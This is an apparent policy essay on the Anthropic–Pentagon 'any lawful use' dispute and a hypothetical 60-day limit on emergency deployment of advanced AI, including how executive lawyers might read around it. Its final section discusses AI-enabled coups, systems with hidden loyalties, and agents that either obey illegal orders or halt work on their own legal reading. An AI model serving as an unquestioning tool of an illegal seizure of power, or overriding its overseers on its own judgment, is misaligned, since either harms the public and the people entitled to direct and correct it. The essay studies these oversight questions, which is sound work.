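In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed whether a supplier could restrict how the government uses its AI. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the facts from the appeals court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans." In January Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. On March 3 he determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

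The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion on September 25 by two votes to one. The majority found that the department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk covered by the procurement statute. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the trade association CCIA, argues that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, arguing that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

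The judges were deciding a procurement case and did not have to say who determines whether a use of AI is lawful. But the contract wording affects that question, at least by inference. Anthropic's terms named two forbidden uses, so the company could judge for itself whether the government had violated them. "Any lawful use" forbids only what the law forbids, and in national security matters the executive branch's lawyers usually interpret the law. Congress has written almost no law on AGI, so the phrase rules out very little there.

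The Pentagon has a respectable case that a company's terms of service are a poor place for limits on the government. Nobody elected Anthropic, and a commander cannot rely on a supplier that might object halfway through an operation. These are reasons for Congress to write the limits, but until it does, the supplier's terms may be the only specific ones. NSPM-11 makes suppliers less likely to insist on their terms because, according to CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, it requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology.

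### An invented clause

The clause below is invented, and no member of Congress has proposed it. The arguments that follow are inferences from what executive branch lawyers have argued about war. No government lawyer is known to have made them about AI.

> If the President orders the emergency deployment of a covered system, the President shall end the deployment within 60 days unless Congress has specifically authorized it. A covered system is one whose capabilities exceed the threshold set under this Act. Nothing in this Act is intended to alter the constitutional authority of Congress or of the President.

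Suppose a foreign government attacks the computers that run American power grids. On March 1 the president orders the project to run a covered system that can find and repair the flaws the attackers are using. Congress does not vote on the order. The president must end the deployment by April 30.

His lawyers could start with the word "deployment". The system runs only in the project's own data centers, and only the project's staff give it instructions. They pass its repairs on to the power companies. A lawyer could conclude that the government has used the system internally but has not deployed it. Other AI legislation gives this reading some support. The Sanders-Casar bill ties approval to "public deployment". Section 1533 of the 2026 defense law, which orders the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems, excludes systems that are used solely for research, development or testing and that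 the Pentagon has not deployed for operational use. It also excludes any system with fewer than 500 users a year. Basumallik and colleagues worry that these exclusions may cover the most powerful systems in the highest-stakes uses, since such a system might have very few users.

This is probably the most dangerous of the narrow readings, because it is so plausible. A system can design its own successor or plan a military campaign without being used outside the building. Congress could define deployment as any use except testing the system itself, but a lawyer could still describe months of AI-run research as a test.

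A lawyer could also dispute what ends a deployment. On April 15, day 45, the project replaces the system with an improved version. The lawyer could say that the president has ended the deployment of one covered system and begun that of another, so the limit moves to June 14. If the project replaced the system every 45 days, it would never reach the limit. This reading resembles the intermittent-hostilities argument about Iran. It is weaker in one way, because the work on the power grid never paused. It is stronger in another, because a new version of a model can differ from the old one in what it can do, whereas the July strikes were aimed at the same country in much the same dispute. A statute that counted days of emergency use, whatever version was running, would block this reading fairly well.

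A lawyer could also argue that the risk is low. The invented clause has no exception for low risk, but neither does the War Powers Resolution, and Koh still relied on low risk. The lawyer could measure the system's capabilities with its safeguards switched on, and say that if the project has blocked the system from writing attack code, what remains may fall below the threshold. He could cite section 1533 again, since it requires the Pentagon to set assessment levels by "ultimate use case-based risk", a term it does not define. How people use a model matters as well as what the model can do. But the project's staff could remove a safeguard in an afternoon, so a threshold measured this way would depend on the project keeping its safeguards in place.

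Suppose also that Congress passes an emergency spending bill on April 20 with $4 billion for the project's computers. Moss's Kosovo opinion would let a lawyer treat the money as approval, despite the word "specifically". This argument would be harder to make for a secret project, which would have no public debate like the one Moss relied on. If the sum were in a classified annex, most members would not know what they had supposedly approved. The multiyear funding that the U.S.-China commission recommended would be poor evidence that Congress approved the response to an emergency years later, but it would let the project continue without asking Congress for more.

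The last sentence of the clause copies section 8(d) of the War Powers Resolution, which Scalia relied on in 1975. The president's lawyers could argue that defending the power grid from a foreign attack is part of his power to repel attacks, that Congress promised not to alter that power, and that the 60-day limit therefore doesn't apply. This argument is stronger while the attack continues than after it has stopped. Without that sentence, the president would still have his constitutional powers, but his lawyers could no longer claim that Congress had agreed with them.

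Some of these arguments conflict, since the system cannot easily be internal research for one purpose and a means of national defense for another. That might not trouble the lawyers much, because they would need only one argument to succeed, and two administrations have already told Congress that the country was in an armed conflict but not in hostilities.

### Where the comparison with war breaks down

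Congress would be in a much stronger position over an AGI project than it is over war. The president's lawyers could not argue from historical practice, because no president has ever run an AGI project. A government project would probably need so much money that only Congress could provide it, and Congress regularly attaches conditions to research it pays for. A president who ignored such a condition would be in Jackson's third category, and it is hard to see how he could show that the Constitution gives control of a research program to him alone.

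The president's legal position would improve once the military began using the system. An order to run it against an enemy's air defenses looks like a tactical decision, which even Koffsky thought Congress should not direct. The law could therefore treat the project differently even if the software stayed the same. Congress would do best to set its limits while the system was clearly still research, and to apply them to the project's money and computers as well as to the president's orders.

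Secrecy, however, would make it harder to tell when the 60-day clock had started for an AGI project than for a military operation. Journalists counted the airstrikes on Libya, and Iran knew when American forces were firing at it, so everyone could agree on the date of the first strike even when they disagreed about its legal consequences. A covered system running in a guarded data center would leave no such public evidence. Perhaps no one outside the project would know that the clock had started or that 60 days had passed.

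Existing arrangements give little confidence on this point. In September 2026, a group of advocates wrote to Trump about the government's new framework for reviewing frontier AI, the most advanced AI models. They objected that the process was confidential and asked him to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The framework covers companies' models, which customers can at least examine.

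Section 1061 of the 2026 defense law is a better model. When the Pentagon waives its own policy on autonomous weapons, it must notify the defense committees within 30 days, in writing and in unclassified form, with its reasons and the waiver's expected duration. The duty depends on a formal act that someone has to sign, which leaves less room for argument than the word "hostilities" does. Basumallik and colleagues still found a gap, because the Pentagon need not send an update if a waiver lasts longer than expected.

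### Other possible interpreters

Congress could give all or part of the job of interpreting the clause to someone other than OLC. The ratings below are judgments about how each alternative would probably perform on a secret AI project.

| Interpreter | Clearance | Technical knowledge | Independence from the president | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLC | Has it | Little; depends on the project | Low; he can overrule it or dismiss its head | Hours to weeks |
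| Courts | Judges have access through their office; private lawyers need clearance | Little, but can hear opposing experts | High | Usually months |
| Inspector general | Has it, with exceptions | Moderate, if given money to hire | Moderate; he can dismiss the inspector | Weeks to months |
| Board with its own staff | Would need it for members and staff | Potentially high | Depends on whether he can dismiss its members | Days, if its staff work inside the project |
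| Congress | Members have access through their office; few aides do | Uneven | High in law, but varies with party loyalty | Days to never |

Courts have the best claim to the final say on what a statute means. They can also handle classified matters. A special court of federal judges has approved classified surveillance since 1978, though it usually hears only the government's side. But somebody has to sue, and the people with the clearest injury might never learn of it. Lawsuits can also be slow. Anthropic had a formal decision to challenge and the money to fight it, and its case still took 206 days from Hegseth's determination to the ruling, more than three 60-day periods.

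An inspector general, the internal watchdog of a federal agency, could find out what was happening much sooner. But inspectors general only investigate and report. They can't issue rulings that bind their agencies, and OLC can interpret the laws that give them their powers. In 2015 OLC concluded that the Justice Department's inspector general had no right to some wiretap, grand jury and credit records, although the statute provided for access to "all records". Congress overturned that reading by passing another law. In 2019 the intelligence agencies' inspector general decided that a whistleblower's complaint about the president's dealings with Ukraine was an "urgent concern", which by law had to go to Congress. OLC disagreed, and the complaint reached Congress only after a public fight. The defense secretary can also block the department's inspector general from some inquiries on national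 security grounds, though Congress must be notified. In January 2025, Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general.

A board with its own engineers would be the best of these at establishing facts, such as when a covered system began running, what it could do without its safeguards, and whether a new version was really new. The staff would matter more than the members. Basumallik and colleagues fear that the very senior members of the Pentagon's AGI committee, who are busy and have nobody assigned to help them, will delegate the work to subordinates with narrower responsibilities. A board's legal rulings would be more vulnerable than its findings of fact, because the president could claim, as he could against Ackerman's tribunal, that his own subordinates cannot bind him. He might also refuse to let the board see the system. Executive branch lawyers often cite *Department of the Navy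 v. Egan* (1988), in which the Supreme Court traced the president's control over secrets to his role as commander in chief. The same opinion left room for Congress to provide otherwise, so the statute would need to grant access explicitly.

Congress did something similar in 1946, when it put atomic energy under a civilian commission and created a joint congressional committee with its own staff. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". Committee members could not settle the meaning of the law by themselves, but they knew enough about the program to change the law when they disliked how the commission was applying it.

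The most promising arrangement would have a board certify the facts that start the 60-day count and a court decide what the statute means. The court would rule by a deadline, at the request of the board or either house of Congress. OLC would still advise the president, but its advice would no longer determine when the count began. Nobody has tested such a scheme, and a president might challenge every part of it.

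### AI systems that read the law for themselves

All of these interpreters would be trying to influence people who can refuse an order, and this may be the part of the comparison with war that becomes least accurate as AI advances. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research group Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that leaders who seize power illegally have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and that AI able to do those people's work would remove the need. They are especially worried about systems loyal to a single leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and small groups with exclusive access to the best models. A government AGI project with a compliant OLC could produce at least the last of these, though this is an inference from their argument and not a claim they make.

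Lawyers restrain presidents partly because other people are reluctant to carry out orders that lawyers consider illegal, as when officials threatened to resign over George W. Bush's surveillance program. An AI agent has no career to protect or prosecution to fear, so it will not check whether an order is legal unless its developers have trained it to care.

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter (2025) propose such training in *Law-Following AI*. They argue that developers should design AI agents to obey the law and refuse orders to break it, especially agents that exercise government power. They warn that agents could otherwise become henchmen, more obedient than any human subordinate. They also think the law could place duties directly on AI agents without granting them rights.

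For the invented clause, the difficulty would be whose interpretation the agent follows. If Congress has not voted by May 1, and OLC has advised that the system's work is internal and that the limit does not apply, every copy of an agent trained to treat OLC's opinions as binding would keep working. There is a fair argument for training it that way, because human employees of the executive branch are also supposed to follow those opinions. But a human employee can hesitate, ask for a second opinion or call a member of Congress.

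If the agent instead follows its own best reading, it may shut down the defense of the power grid over a disputed word. The president could reasonably object that nobody elected it. Its reading would also depend on choices its developers made in training, so they would become interpreters of the statute without being appointed. If the agent were told to predict what a court would hold, it would mostly be guessing, because judges have said so little about limits of this kind.

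A more modest design would have the agent refuse an order only when no reasonable reading of the law allows it. Here, where the meaning of "deployment" is open to reasonable dispute, the agent would keep working and send a record of the order, the date and the legal advice to a cleared overseer outside the project. The president's lawyers could still be wrong about the clause, but the overseer would know that day 60 had passed. An administration might reject a system that reports on it, and under NSPM-11 it already expects its AI to answer to the chain of command. Congress would have to require the reporting before funding the system.
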